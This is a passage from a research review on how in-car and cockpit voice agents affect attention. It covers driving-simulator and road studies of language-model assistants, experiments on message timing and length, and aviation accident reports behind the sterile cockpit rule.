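| Lane position | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Lower figures mean steadier driving, so the drivers were steadiest with the ChatGPT agent on all three measures. The researchers calculated 21 measures, and chance alone might make one look significant. Chance is unlikely to have produced three differences this clear, although the measures overlap, since a driver who swerves less will probably do better on two of them.

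How the agent caused this is less clear. It spoke only to introduce itself, to comment after incidents, and when called, and Bond and colleagues suggest that this led drivers to save their conversations for easy moments. That fits the theory that control over timing matters. But drivers put only 251 questions and comments to the agent, an average of about six each, not counting exchanges about the incidents. A few chose not to talk to it at all, so most of the driving must have taken place in silence. The researchers did not compare the stretches with and without talk, which would have shown whether conversation steadied the driving.

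The agent also failed to deal properly with about 35 percent of requests, because of lost connections, misheard speech and its lack of access to the car's other systems. Drivers liked it anyway, so popularity is weak evidence that an agent is helping. Of the 39 drivers, 25 ranked it first and 12 preferred no agent. Drivers also had more emotional trust in it than in the scripted agent, and one asked it whether it was all right to overtake the vehicle ahead, which the agent couldn't see.

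### Is steadier driving safer?

A driver who weaves less is less likely to leave her lane, and one who brakes gently may have seen the problem early. But earlier research found that mental load can also steady a driver's steering while making her slower to brake, so the improvement in lane position is consistent with the conversation either helping or distracting the driver.

Forward acceleration is just as ambiguous. When a child steps into the road, the right response may be to brake as hard as possible, which makes the driving less steady. A smoother record could mean the driver noticed the child sooner or didn't brake hard enough.

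Reaction times, collisions and the closest distance to each hazard would help to distinguish between these explanations. Bond and colleagues report none of them, although every drive included incidents in which they could have been measured. Their results are a good reason to doubt that a chatty agent always makes driving worse, but not yet a reason to think that it prevents crashes.

### Keeping tired drivers awake

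The case for a talking agent is strongest when the driver is close to falling asleep. In *Effects of Adopting Voice Assistants Countermeasures on Alerting Drowsy Drivers Across Age* (*Applied Ergonomics*, 2025), Zhang, Carsten and colleagues had 29 men stay awake for 16 hours and then follow a truck along a simulated motorway in a dark room. Each man came back on five nights, a week apart. The voice assistant started only when he rated his sleepiness at 7 or more out of 9 and scored no more than 70 percent on a test in which he pressed a button when a shape changed.

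For three and a half minutes, one of five things then happened:

- the assistant stayed silent;
- it played a poem in French, which none of the men understood;
- it played Chinese poems that they knew well;
- it played these poems a line at a time, and the driver repeated each line;
- it played a line, and the driver recited the next one from memory.

Speaking helped much more than listening. Average sleepiness afterwards was 8.0 with no assistant, 6.3 after repeating lines and 5.3 after supplying them. While repeating lines, the men weaved about a quarter less than in silence, and their skin conducted electricity better, which is a sign of arousal.

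The button test results were less encouraging. Among drivers aged 35 or under, accuracy afterwards did not differ reliably between any of the five conditions, so feeling more awake did not clearly improve their responses. Drivers aged 36 to 60 scored 65 percent after supplying lines and 43 percent after silence, but they did just as well (66 percent) after only listening to the familiar poems.

In *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, describes the helpful conditions as conversation, which overstates what the drivers were doing. They were reciting poems they knew by heart, and the assistant was an experimenter playing recordings. Real conversation takes more thought, which might make a driver more alert or more distracted. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which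 recalling a narrow escape did not relieve fatigue, and suggest that the task was too demanding.

The study also did not measure how long the benefit lasted. In other research described in the paper, the effect of self-chosen music lasted 12 to 25 minutes. A short-lived boost could do harm if it persuades a driver to carry on for another hour. An agent that detects a very sleepy driver should probably use the few minutes it gains to direct her to somewhere she can stop.

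Older work found similar effects on how alert drivers feel. Large, Burnett and colleagues (2018), in *Driven to discussion*, found that people who talked with a digital assistant reported less sleepiness and needed less effort to stay awake. Papachristos, Merritt and colleagues (2024), in *Sound strategies for safe driving*, tried music and interactive story games, and warned that badly designed voice tasks may distract the drivers they are meant to stimulate.

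Researchers do not agree, however, on what an alert driver looks like. Large and colleagues treat looking less at the centre of the road as a good sign, because staring straight ahead can mean that a driver has stopped taking in the surroundings. Zhang and colleagues treat looking at the centre more as a good sign. They also take more variable speed as evidence of alertness, while Bond and colleagues take less variable acceleration as evidence of safer driving. Each interpretation may be right for its own experiment, since a man who has been awake for 16 hours has different problems from a rested student. But with such different interpretations, almost any change in gaze or speed during a conversation could pass for an improvement.

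### Small talk in a car that drives itself

Fatigue is also a problem for people with nothing to do. A car with Level 3 automation drives itself under certain conditions but prompts the driver to take over when it can't continue driving itself, so the driver has to stay ready through long stretches of boredom. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent with 40 people in a real Level 3 car on a closed track in Australia.

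Participants watched videos during half an hour of more varied automated driving, then sat through seven identical three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, an agent called Zoe, which also ran on GPT-4, started a two-minute conversation with 25 of them, while the other 15 heard nothing. Zoe asked the 25 what they could see around them and whether they had noticed any wildlife.

Sleepiness ratings fell among people who talked to Zoe and kept rising among those who didn't, and the difference was statistically significant by the seventh lap. On video, people who talked to the agent looked around more and fidgeted less, though some yawning continued.

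The participants were not very sleepy just before the conversation, when their average rating was 4.3 out of 9, far below the 7 that Zhang and colleagues required. They also gave their ratings aloud to a safety driver sitting beside them, the last one only about a minute after the conversation ended. Because the study compared the conversation with silence, it can't show whether a language model works better than a radio programme or a recorded question.

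In a Level 3 car, how well the person takes over matters most. Everyone in the study faced a takeover request on the last lap, but Cockram and colleagues did not analyse how well they responded. They describe an earlier simulator experiment in which people who heard recorded hazard alerts, reminders and chat every three minutes were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully. Mahajan and Large add that drivers in their study benefited even though they said little, because listening actively also kept them alert. This conflicts with the weak effect of listening on the men who followed the truck, perhaps because they heard a poem, which, unlike messages about the road, gives a listener nothing to do.

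The topic of conversation may therefore matter as much as the conversation itself. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which people who were free to do other things while the car drove watched the road and took over control better when they answered questions related to driving. Zoe's questions about the surroundings followed the same principle. One participant pointed out that even these questions carry a risk, because a driver asked to describe the view may take her eyes off the road to look at it.

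Zoe's speaking first also caused some confusion. One participant reached for the steering wheel when the voice began, apparently mistaking it for a takeover request. This did no harm on a test track, but if an agent often chats in a voice that resembles the car's warnings, drivers may learn to ignore both. Some participants who were alert because they already distrusted the automation found the agent distracting.

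These results complicate the earlier rule for deciding when to speak, which scored silence as zero. Silence is itself a risk if the driver is drifting off, so a remark with little informational value may still be worth making. This applies only when the road is easy and the driver is tired. Cockram and colleagues think their findings could extend to aviation, railways and control rooms, where people also watch automated systems for hours. That is plausible for a pilot in the middle of a long flight or an operator on a quiet night shift, though the study included neither. The findings have little bearing on a surgeon in the middle of an operation, because the work already demands close attention.

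### Hazards, emotions and new drivers

A search found no later experiments on how people react to a sudden hazard while talking with a language-model agent. The existing studies came close. The Gemini Live team paused the conversation when real hazards arose on the road, the ChatGPT team staged hazards but did not report reaction times, and the Level 3 team staged a takeover but did not analyse it.

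*Driver Assistant* (2025) describes an experiment with people in automated cars who are busy with something else, at four levels of road risk. It compares fixed alerts, such as "Construction zone approaching", with messages from a language model meant to persuade them to look at the road. This could show whether an agent gives good warnings, but not what happens when the car ahead stops while a driver is discussing dinner.

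None of these experiments tested emotional topics either. Most of the talk in the ChatGPT study was light, such as trivia, jokes, and questions about the weather or the speed limit. Only 18 of the 251 questions and comments were personal. A driver who tells an agent about a divorce may be under far more mental load, and a language model will continue that conversation for as long as the driver likes.

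The same sentence can be more or less demanding depending on how the agent delivers it, including the emotion in its voice. Bond and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Clifford Nass's team in which drivers had fewer accidents when the car's voice matched their mood. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people heard spoken reminders in a simulator, and a "frozen" style combined with an alto pitch raised both stress and mental load. Results from a test that uses one pleasant voice may therefore not apply to another.

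The studies also largely left out new drivers. The ChatGPT and Level 3 studies required at least two years' driving experience, and the drowsiness study required more than three. The Gemini Live study included people as young as 18, but only six of its target group of 24 were under 25. According to the cognitive control hypothesis, practice protects a driver's reactions from mental load. If that is right, new drivers have less protection, and results from experienced drivers will understate their risk.

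## Experiments on when to speak, wait or stay silent

The road test of Gemini Live and the simulator study of the ChatGPT agent measured how talking to an agent affects a driver, but did not compare good moments for talking with bad ones. Other experiments have, and some also tested delaying a message or leaving it out. Most of these other experiments asked people what they preferred, though, and a driver may prefer an unsafe moment.

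### Good and bad moments

In *Is Now A Good Time?*, Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019) sent 63 drivers around a 16-mile loop of motorway, suburban and city roads. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked, "Is now a good time?" The drivers had to imagine that the car had non-critical information they might like to know. Each driver answered yes or no about 43 times, for a total of 2,734 answers.

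Drivers preferred the car to speak when they were going straight at a constant speed or had stopped. They particularly disliked it speaking in the middle of a manoeuvre or when they had gone off the route. Susak, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *ProVoice* that drivers in that study were also less available as they approached a junction or roundabout, and more available when cruising in light traffic. Some bad moments came from surprises that a map could not predict, such as a cyclist or a car that nearly backed into the driver.

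This pattern fits the theory that load most harms tasks that need judgement, since a driver has to think harder at a roundabout than on a straight road. But Semmens and colleagues measured drivers' preferences, not their safety, and Kim (2019) points out that the few studies of good moments while driving all rely on such subjective measures. Drivers often don't notice the load they are under, so a "yes" may only mean that the driver missed a problem, which makes it weaker evidence than a "no". For example, drivers like to receive messages while stopped at a light, but the Utah experiments suggest that the distraction can last after the light turns green.

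The data may also leave out the most demanding moments of driving, because the researchers told drivers to stay silent if they felt uncomfortable answering and scheduled the drives to avoid rush hour.

People also differ widely in how available they think they are. In *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Gupta and Martelaro (2025) put a similar question to 22 people in a simulated self-driving car, who mostly played a game, watched lectures or read stories. Participants called 63 percent of 700 moments good, but individuals ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Some were always available, some put their own task first, and for others it depended on what was happening in the task or on their state of mind. An agent can simply follow these preferences when the car drives itself, but a person who is driving may be unsafe to interrupt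 even if they always say yes.

The subject of a message matters too. Susak and colleagues describe a road study by Schmidt and colleagues in which a hidden person operated the assistant. On average, 82.5 percent of drivers were likely to respond faster to suggestions about the trip, such as a new route, a parking space or a fuel stop, than to less related ones, such as scheduling a work appointment. Perhaps drivers already have the trip in mind and so have less to recall before choosing. But a fast response doesn't show that a message was worth giving. The less related suggestions included taking a break because of tiredness, which could matter far more to safety than a parking space.

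In *Perfect Timing*, Werneke and Kleen conclude that the best time for a warning depends on its urgency, not on the driving situation. They recommend giving information 26.5 seconds before a possible hazard and a warning 12.1 seconds before it. At 50 miles per hour, the car is then about 590 and 270 metres away. They chose these times to make such systems acceptable to drivers, so the figures don't show what prevents crashes. An agent that knows about a traffic jam 26 seconds ahead can let the driver finish changing lanes before it speaks, but at 12 seconds it has little time to wait.

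### An agent that always speaks against one that chooses

Hamid and colleagues tested delay and silence directly in their study of passengers. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets and rode in the front passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. One version of the agent spoke as soon as anything happened. The other spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or stayed silent, depending on what the researchers had planned for each event. For events where both versions spoke, they played the same recording.

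Each rider experienced six kinds of event with each version of the agent. She watched the road during two of them, did a counting task on her phone with regular breaks for advertisements during another two, and watched videos on her phone during the last two. She then rated the agent from 1 to 7. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the agent that always spoke and the second is for the selective one.

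| Event | Rider's activity | Selective agent | Interruption | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching videos | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| Later arrival time | Counting task | Delayed | 4.02 → 2.56 | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
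| Blocked drop-off point | Watching videos | Delayed | 4.34 → 2.51 | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Immediate | 1.90 → 2.46 | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Average | | | 3.71 → 2.14 | 4.50 → 5.09 | 4.51 → 3.71 |

Riders felt much less interrupted by the selective agent and found its decisions more appropriate, but they rated it less useful. Their average trust in its decisions was almost identical (4.95 and 4.96).

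Some of the fall in interruption ratings was inevitable, because a silent agent can hardly interrupt. The two delayed messages are better evidence, because riders heard the same words either way. When the words came later, the average interruption rating fell from 4.18 to 2.54 and appropriateness rose by about a point.

The firmest finding is that riders felt less interrupted with the selective agent. Both versions spoke at the same time about the emergency vehicle, but riders found the selective agent's message slightly more interrupting, by 0.56 points. A voice may be more startling after a quiet stretch, or the difference may be due to chance. Either way, it gives a rough idea of how much ratings can shift for reasons other than a message's timing. Interruption ratings for the other five events fell by much more than this, but the average gain in appropriateness (0.59) was only slightly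 larger. When riders rated each version as a whole, the differences in appropriateness, trust and satisfaction could all have been due to chance.

### Why delay kept a message's value and silence lost it

Almost all of the fall in usefulness came from the three silent events, where the average rating dropped from 4.04 to 2.45. The average for the two delayed messages barely changed, from 4.54 to 4.50. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely." A new arrival time is just as true 20 seconds later, and a rider who learns that her drop-off point is blocked can still choose another one. Delay would do more harm to a message that expires quickly, such as an announcement of a slight slowdown, which has little point 20 seconds after the rider has felt it.

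Silence scored low partly because riders were rating the usefulness of a message they never heard. The appropriateness ratings are more informative. Riders clearly preferred silence about the slight slowdown, but not clearly about the pedestrian or the roadworks, even though they were watching the road and could see both. If riders wanted only information, they should have preferred silence most when they could already see what was happening.

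Their comments suggest that some also wanted proof that the car had detected the event. One said that hearing a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." Another complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." When the agent is silent, the rider can't tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or said nothing because the rider could already see him.

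How riders interpreted silence seems to have depended on how much they already trusted self-driving cars. Riders with more trust found the selective agent more appropriate compared with the one that always spoke, with a very strong correlation of 0.79. So although average trust did not change, some riders were content with silence while others wanted to be told.

Hamid and colleagues suggest separating acknowledgement from explanation. The agent could say "pedestrian" at once and leave out the rest. Several participants asked for something like this, but the experiment didn't test it.

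These results may not hold for drivers. Unless the car is doing part of the driving, drivers have to brake for pedestrians themselves, so they don't need proof that the car has noticed a pedestrian. Silence about visible events should therefore bother them less than it bothered the riders. But interruptions are more dangerous for drivers, who may lose track of another car rather than their place in a video.

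Delay is also riskier for drivers than for people doing the counting task. The researchers programmed the breaks in that task and knew when they would come, but a driver's next 20 seconds may be harder than the present ones.

### When more speech may cost less attention

Silence can also take up attention, especially when the user has asked for something. A language-model agent may need most of a minute to find an address in an email, check the battery and plan a charging stop. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of such an agent with 45 people in a mock-up of a car. Both versions acknowledged requests with a clicking sound and the words "I am planning" on the screen. One then said nothing until its final answer. The other reported its steps aloud and on the screen every five seconds, and gave a slightly shorter final answer. Tasks took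 26 or 45 seconds with either version, and people did them with and without a simple driving task.

When the agent gave progress reports, people thought it was much faster and trusted it slightly more. They also rated their workload about 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Most of this drop was in frustration. Ratings of mental demand and time pressure did not differ reliably, so the reports made the wait less annoying but did not clearly free up any attention.

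The driving was also very easy. People clicked a mouse to stop the car drifting out of its lane, and there was no traffic. This task did not reliably raise their workload compared with sitting still, so the experiment can't show how progress reports affect people in a demanding moment. The researchers didn't report how well people kept to their lane.

On a real road, progress reports would expose the driver to speech for longer. In the 45-second task, the quiet agent spoke only during the last 12 seconds, while the agent that gave progress reports spoke on and off from the fifth second. If each five-second stretch of road again has a 5 percent chance of becoming demanding, the quiet agent's answer overlaps three stretches, and the chance that at least one becomes demanding is about 14 percent. The other agent's reports and final answer span eight stretches, which raises the chance to about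 34 percent.

Kirmayr and colleagues compare a long final answer to one long glance at a screen, and short reports to several brief glances. One participant said of the final answer that "a complete dump is harder to absorb." This is a reasonable argument for breaking up speech, since a driver can focus on the road between the pieces. But the total length of the speech also matters, and an agent could get much of this benefit by pausing between the sentences of its final answer.

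Whether reports save attention overall depends on what they replace. They do so if:

n × u < w + s

Here n is the number of reports, u is the attention each one takes, w is the attention the user would otherwise spend wondering what is happening or checking the screen, and s is the attention saved by a shorter final answer. Suppose u is 0.5, w is 2 and s is 0.5. Six reports take 3 units of attention and save at most 2.5, so silence is better. But if a single early report removes three-quarters of w, it takes 0.5 and saves 1.5. The best number of reports may therefore be one or two.

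When driving is demanding, as when merging, the attention a spoken report takes rises steeply, while the attention the driver spends waiting for news probably falls because she isn't thinking about her charging stop. More speech is therefore likely to take less attention overall only when the user is waiting for something she asked for, the road is easy and the reports need no reply.

Kirmayr and colleagues left out the most useful comparison, a version that gave only a minimal cue such as "working on it". They considered including it but decided not to because earlier research had already shown that such cues make waits seem shorter. They argue that reports need to say what the agent is doing. That may be right for trust, but a few words might be enough to stop a driver wondering.

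In interviews, participants wanted detailed reports at first and fewer once the agent had proved reliable. They wanted more detail again when a request was ambiguous or a mistake would be costly, such as when sending an email, and many wanted a way to mute the agent. Starting with a lot of speech is a drawback for a driver, because the agent would talk most when she is least used to it. She could build up trust in the agent while parked.

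### Telling the user what silence means

The two studies tested silence in different situations, which may explain why they seem to disagree about it. The riders in the self-driving car hadn't asked for anything, so silence was normal and speech interrupted them, while the people in the mock-up had asked a question and were waiting for an answer. In both studies, some people wanted a sign that the machine had detected something, such as a pedestrian or a request.

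A driver who asks a question and gets no answer may not know whether the agent didn't hear her, is still working, or is waiting because of the traffic. If she assumes it didn't hear and asks again, the agent's silence has caused the distraction it was meant to avoid. The agent could prevent this by saying "after the junction" before it goes quiet, or by explaining once, before the drive, that it sometimes delays answers because of traffic. None of these experiments tested either idea, but both would add very little speech.

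### Shorter messages for busier drivers

When an agent does have to speak, it can say less. In a 2024 virtual reality study, researchers first gave 12 people driving directions while they memorised numbers. The directions ranged from a single word ("Right") to a full sentence with the street, distance and lane. Nine of the 12 preferred detailed directions when the memory task was easy, and ten preferred brief ones when it was hard. During the hard task, half of them also wanted slower speech and eight valued hearing a message twice, so an agent should not rush a short message.

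The researchers then had 30 people drive through 13 junctions in a virtual city. Software estimated each driver's load and chose the length and speed of the directions and whether to repeat them. The adapted directions reduced the variance of the steering-wheel angle by about a third compared with directions in a fixed format, but the number of collisions did not differ reliably. The researchers also reported faster responses, although their test statistics are too small to support that at the usual significance threshold.

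Steadier steering is ambiguous evidence, as it was in the ChatGPT study. Drivers also need directions to choose their route, so a preference for short directions doesn't mean that a short list of restaurants is harmless in heavy traffic. Directions can also be too short. One participant wanted a longer message at a flyover because it wasn't clear what the road would be like after the turn. An extra phrase could help a driver who is overloaded because she doesn't know what to do next, provided it comes early enough.

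### Tuning an agent to one person

Since people differ so much, a designer might let each user train the agent. Susak and colleagues tried this with 19 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. On each short drive, the assistant offered to change the route to a different parking space. The driver then rated how mentally demanding, predictable and useful the assistant had been, and an algorithm used the ratings to choose the next design. The algorithm adjusted the volume of an alert, two visual signals and how independently the assistant acted, from doing nothing to changing the route without asking.

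Over the repeated drives, participants reported less mental demand and gave higher ratings for predictability and usefulness. But each person drove the same route 28 times, so practice alone could have made the drive feel easier. The researchers began each half of the experiment with randomly chosen designs, but didn't include any in the later drives to check whether ratings would keep improving anyway. They also didn't test when the assistant should speak, so the study provides no evidence about personalizing that timing.

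Its most relevant finding is that the best-rated designs had, on average, an assistant that acted unless the driver objected. One participant disliked being asked for approval because "you are taking attention away from the driver to ask them a question." This fits the earlier evidence that answering takes more attention than listening. Acting by default doesn't suit every decision, however. The same participant pointed out that the assistant might choose paid parking for someone who wanted a free space, and another preferred to be asked.

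Personal tuning therefore seems most suitable for easy moments, when a bad choice would mainly annoy the driver. An agent that learns from drivers' ratings could also learn to talk when drivers enjoy it but it is unsafe.

### Rules of timing and length

These results, together with the earlier experiments, support a handful of rules for drivers. None of the rules has been shown to prevent crashes.

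| Rule | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hold messages that aren't urgent while the driver is manoeuvring, lost or approaching a junction. | Semmens and colleagues found that drivers disliked messages at these times on real roads, and theory predicts more interference then. | Moderate |
| Prefer steady, straight driving. Use a stop only if the message will end well before the car moves. | Drivers liked both moments, but the Utah experiments found that distraction can outlast a task. | Moderate for the preference, weak for safety |
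| Delay a message that will stay useful, and check the road again before giving it. | Hamid and colleagues found that delay reduced interruption without a clear loss of usefulness. | Moderate for passengers, weak for drivers |
| Leave out minor news, but briefly acknowledge important events when the car is driving itself. | Riders preferred silence about a slight slowdown. Support for brief acknowledgements comes only from their comments. | Weak |
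| Time a warning by the hazard. | Werneke and Kleen found that urgency determined the best timing. | Moderate for acceptance, untested for crashes |
| Confirm a request at once, and report progress sparingly on easy roads. | Kirmayr and colleagues found that reports reduced frustration, but tested neither fewer reports nor real traffic. | Moderate for frustration, weak for attention |
| Use fewer words when the driver is busy, without speaking faster. | People preferred this in virtual reality and steered more steadily, but did not clearly have fewer collisions. | Weak to moderate |

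The rules conflict when a driver asks the agent to search for something and the road then becomes difficult. She may want to know how the search is going, but drivers least want to hear from a car at such moments. The agent should wait, because a badly timed report could cause a crash, while a longer silence would probably only frustrate her.

Some of this should apply to other work. Machine operators have breaks between batches that are easier to predict than gaps in traffic, so waiting to speak may work better for them than for drivers. Progress reports may suit pilots and surgeons less. Kirmayr and colleagues warn that reports may interfere when both tasks use the same channel, and pilots have to listen to air traffic control and surgeons to their team. Even a report that needs no reply could keep them from hearing something they have to hear.

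## Cockpits, operating rooms and machinery: accident reports and observation at work

Pilots and surgeons have to talk to do their jobs, so an agent that works with them has to distinguish necessary talk from unnecessary talk rather than go quiet whenever the work gets hard. Aviation has the most detailed evidence on this because airliners carry cockpit voice recorders. After a crash, investigators can compare what the crew said with what the aircraft did, second by second. Accident reports show how attention failed, but they can't show how often the same talk did no harm.

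### Idle talk on the way into Charlotte

Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 crashed on the morning of 11 September 1974 while descending towards Charlotte, North Carolina, over patches of dense fog. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., Charlotte, North Carolina* (1975) that the captain and the first officer, who was flying, chatted on and off about things unrelated to the flight until about two and a half minutes before the crash. They then spent 35 seconds discussing whether a tower they could see belonged to Carowinds, an amusement park.

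During those 35 seconds, the aircraft sank below 1,800 feet. It should have held that height until it passed Ross Intersection, which was still more than a mile ahead. A warning tone sounded when the aircraft was 1,000 feet above the ground, and one of the pilots silenced it. The aircraft crossed Ross 450 feet too low and hit the ground 34 seconds later, about three miles short of the runway. Of the 82 people on board, 72 died.

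The NTSB concluded that the chat distracted the pilots and contributed to the accident, but it couldn't establish exactly why they lost track of their height. They may also have confused height above sea level, which the captain gave for Ross, with height above the airport, which their main altimeters showed. The two differed by more than 700 feet. Pilots could make that mistake without chatting, so this possibility weakens the accident as evidence against idle talk.

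The investigators suspected that many pilots considered the silenced tone a nuisance, which is unsurprising, since every aircraft has to pass 1,000 feet to land. Pilots would probably also learn to ignore an agent that reads out routine facts on every approach.

### A faulty light over the Everglades

The crew of Eastern Flight 401 were dealing with a landing-gear light, not chatting idly, before the plane crashed near Miami on 29 December 1972. The green light, which was meant to confirm that the nose wheel was locked down, had not come on. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes how the crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to fix the light. The first officer took out its lens and jammed it while putting it back. The captain sent the second officer below the cockpit to look at the wheel, and a maintenance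 specialist on board went to help. Meanwhile, the aircraft began to descend.

The crew had three chances to notice:

- 94 seconds before the crash, a half-second chime indicated that the aircraft was 250 feet from its set height. Nobody mentioned it.
- 32 seconds before the crash, a controller asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" He had just seen a height of 900 feet on his radar display. The crew replied that they would like to turn back.
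- 7 seconds before the crash, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board. The controller testified that he had not been worried, because his display often briefly showed wrong altitudes. He said he called because the flight was nearing the edge of his airspace. The crew probably thought he was asking about the light. If he had asked about their altitude, they would have had half a minute to check it.

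A ban on idle talk would not have helped, because the crew were talking about the aircraft. An agent that stayed silent because the pilots were busy would have withheld the one message they needed. The wording of the message also matters. "Altitude 900 feet" takes less time to say than the controller's question and tells the pilots where to look.

### The checklist that nobody started

Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 156 people. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. NTSB (1988) tried to explain how two experienced pilots could forget such a basic step.

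The first officer normally extended the flaps as the aircraft began to taxi. That day, at about that time, he had to write down a recorded airport bulletin and then look up whether the aircraft could use a newly assigned runway. By the time he finished, they had passed the place where he usually extended the flaps, and he may have assumed from habit that he had done so. The crew should have caught the mistake with the taxi checklist, which had flaps as its first item, but the captain didn't call for it and the first officer didn't ask about it. An automatic warning should also have sounded as they began the takeoff, but it had no electrical power.

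Many pilots who are interrupted halfway through a checklist keep a thumb on the last item they completed, but this doesn't help if they haven't started the checklist. The NTSB pointed out that an event, such as the cabin door closing or the last engine starting, prompts each of the other checklists before takeoff. Pilots could do the taxi checklist at any time while taxiing, so nothing prompted them to start it. Most of the interruptions were ordinary parts of the job, although the captain had also started three conversations unrelated to it.

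An agent that knew the flaps were up could have reminded the crew. But reminders can weaken the habit they are meant to support. One pilot is supposed to call out when the plane is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. At the NTSB's hearing, a management professor said that this pilot often waits for the automatic alert, which sounds later, and then makes the call. An agent that announces every step in advance encourages pilots to wait for it in the same way. It would be better for the agent to speak only when a step is overdue.

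### The sterile cockpit rule

The Charlotte crash was one of the accidents that led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to adopt what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. The rule, set out in the FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981), bars airlines from requiring crews to perform duties during a critical phase of flight that aren't needed to operate the aircraft safely, such as ordering galley supplies by radio or pointing out sights to passengers. It also bars pilots from doing anything then that could distract them, including eating meals, unrelated reading and "nonessential conversations", for which the FAA's examples were politics and the passing scenery.

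The critical phases are taxiing, takeoff, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet except cruise. The FAA first proposed counting everything except cruise. Several commenters objected that this was unworkable on short flights, which have little or no cruise, and suggested a fixed height instead. Another argued that conversation keeps crews alert, which the FAA said partly persuaded it to narrow the rule. The 10,000-foot line is therefore a practical compromise, much like NHTSA's 12-second limit on looking away from the road, and isn't based on a measured jump in workload at that height. The current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) keeps the same phases and adds restrictions on personal wireless devices.

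The rule leaves room for urgent messages. A flight attendant may enter the cockpit during a critical phase to report a serious illness but not a broken coffee maker. An agent also needs to weigh the value of a message against the disruption it causes, but the FAA relies on a trained person's judgement to do this.

To justify the rule, the FAA reviewed 475 reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which flight crews report incidents voluntarily. The error involved an altitude alert in 209 of them, an equipment malfunction in 91 and a checklist in 40. Someone had judged distraction to be the cause in every report, so the reports show that distraction leads to errors, but not how often it does or how many errors a ban would prevent. One commenter asked whether the FAA had picked the reports at random, and the FAA didn't say in its reply.

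### What incident reports say about compliance

Pilots kept breaking the sterile cockpit rule, usually without meaning to. *The Sterile Cockpit* (Sumwalt, 1993) reviewed 63 ASRS reports related to the rule. The aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude in 48 percent of them and off course in 14 percent. Another 14 percent involved runway transgressions, 8 percent involved taking off or landing without clearance, and 14 percent had no particular consequence. The most common breach was idle talk between the pilots. Almost a quarter of the reports involved flight attendants visiting or calling the cockpit.

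By 2018, the system had received reports of breaches from nearly 500 pilots, according to General Aviation News (2018). Neither figure can be turned into a rate, because a pilot who chats at 5,000 feet and lands safely has little reason to report it. The introduction to ASRS Directline's *Issue Number 4* (1993) credits the rule with reducing the hazards of cockpit distraction but gives no figures, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

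Anecdotes are also unreliable. General Aviation News describes a Continental DC-9 that landed in Houston in 1996 with its wheels up, after the pilots had discussed the captain's tennis game. Key Dismukes of NASA and two colleagues seem to refer to the same landing in ASRS Directline's *Issue Number 10* (1998), but they attribute it to the crew's preoccupation with an approach that was going badly.

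Dismukes's team also found that the sterile cockpit rule permits some conversations that distract crews. They analysed 107 reports in which crews had neglected one task while attending to another. In 68 of them, the crew said communication had distracted them, and most of the discussions were about the flight. In one case, a captain was explaining the arrival route to a newly hired copilot, who was flying by hand. The copilot descended 400 feet too far, and the captain was so busy talking that he didn't notice the speed brakes were out. The rule permits that conversation, although much of it could have waited until the aircraft had levelled off.

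Dismukes and his co-authors advise pilots approaching a new altitude or a turn to break off any conversation that isn't extremely urgent. They also advise pilots to pause often to check their instruments, even when little is happening. The researchers note that stopping goes against the natural flow of conversation, so an agent could help by leaving such pauses itself.

Airlines also had to tell flight attendants when the quiet period applied. Some crews made an announcement at 10,000 feet, which took one pilot's attention away from flying. Sumwalt mentions that some airlines adopted a less distracting solution, a light that the pilots switch on and off. An agent could use a small light, rather than speech, to show that it is holding messages back.

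### What would be the equivalent on a road?

A rule tied to phases suits aviation because pilots know in advance when the busy phases will begin. They can read the boundary off an altimeter, and they cross it only twice on a normal flight. They are also trained professionals whom a regulator can penalise, and a long flight leaves them hours for conversation outside the restricted phases.

Driving has no such boundary. Existing limits in cars mostly use a crude test, such as whether the car is moving. The closest equivalent would be a list of places and manoeuvres, such as junctions and lane changes, but demanding moments on a road are short and frequent. Suppose a half-hour drive across a city passes 40 junctions, and the agent stays silent from 10 seconds before each one until 5 seconds after it. It would be silent for a third of the drive, and the gaps would average 30 seconds. A long answer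 would rarely fit, so in a city a phase rule would also have to limit the length of answers.

The rule's exemption for cruise can also lead to mistakes. Sumwalt quotes a commuter pilot who often cruised at 8,000 feet, where conversation is legal. He and his colleague were used to talking there and missed an altitude. He suggested that crews on such flights should go quiet at a set distance from the airport instead. An agent that treats a straight motorway as a safe place to talk could similarly keep talking until the car reaches a traffic jam. No list of places can cover surprises, so a rule based on the phases of a task can only set a minimum for when an agent keeps quiet.

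### Counting interruptions in operating rooms

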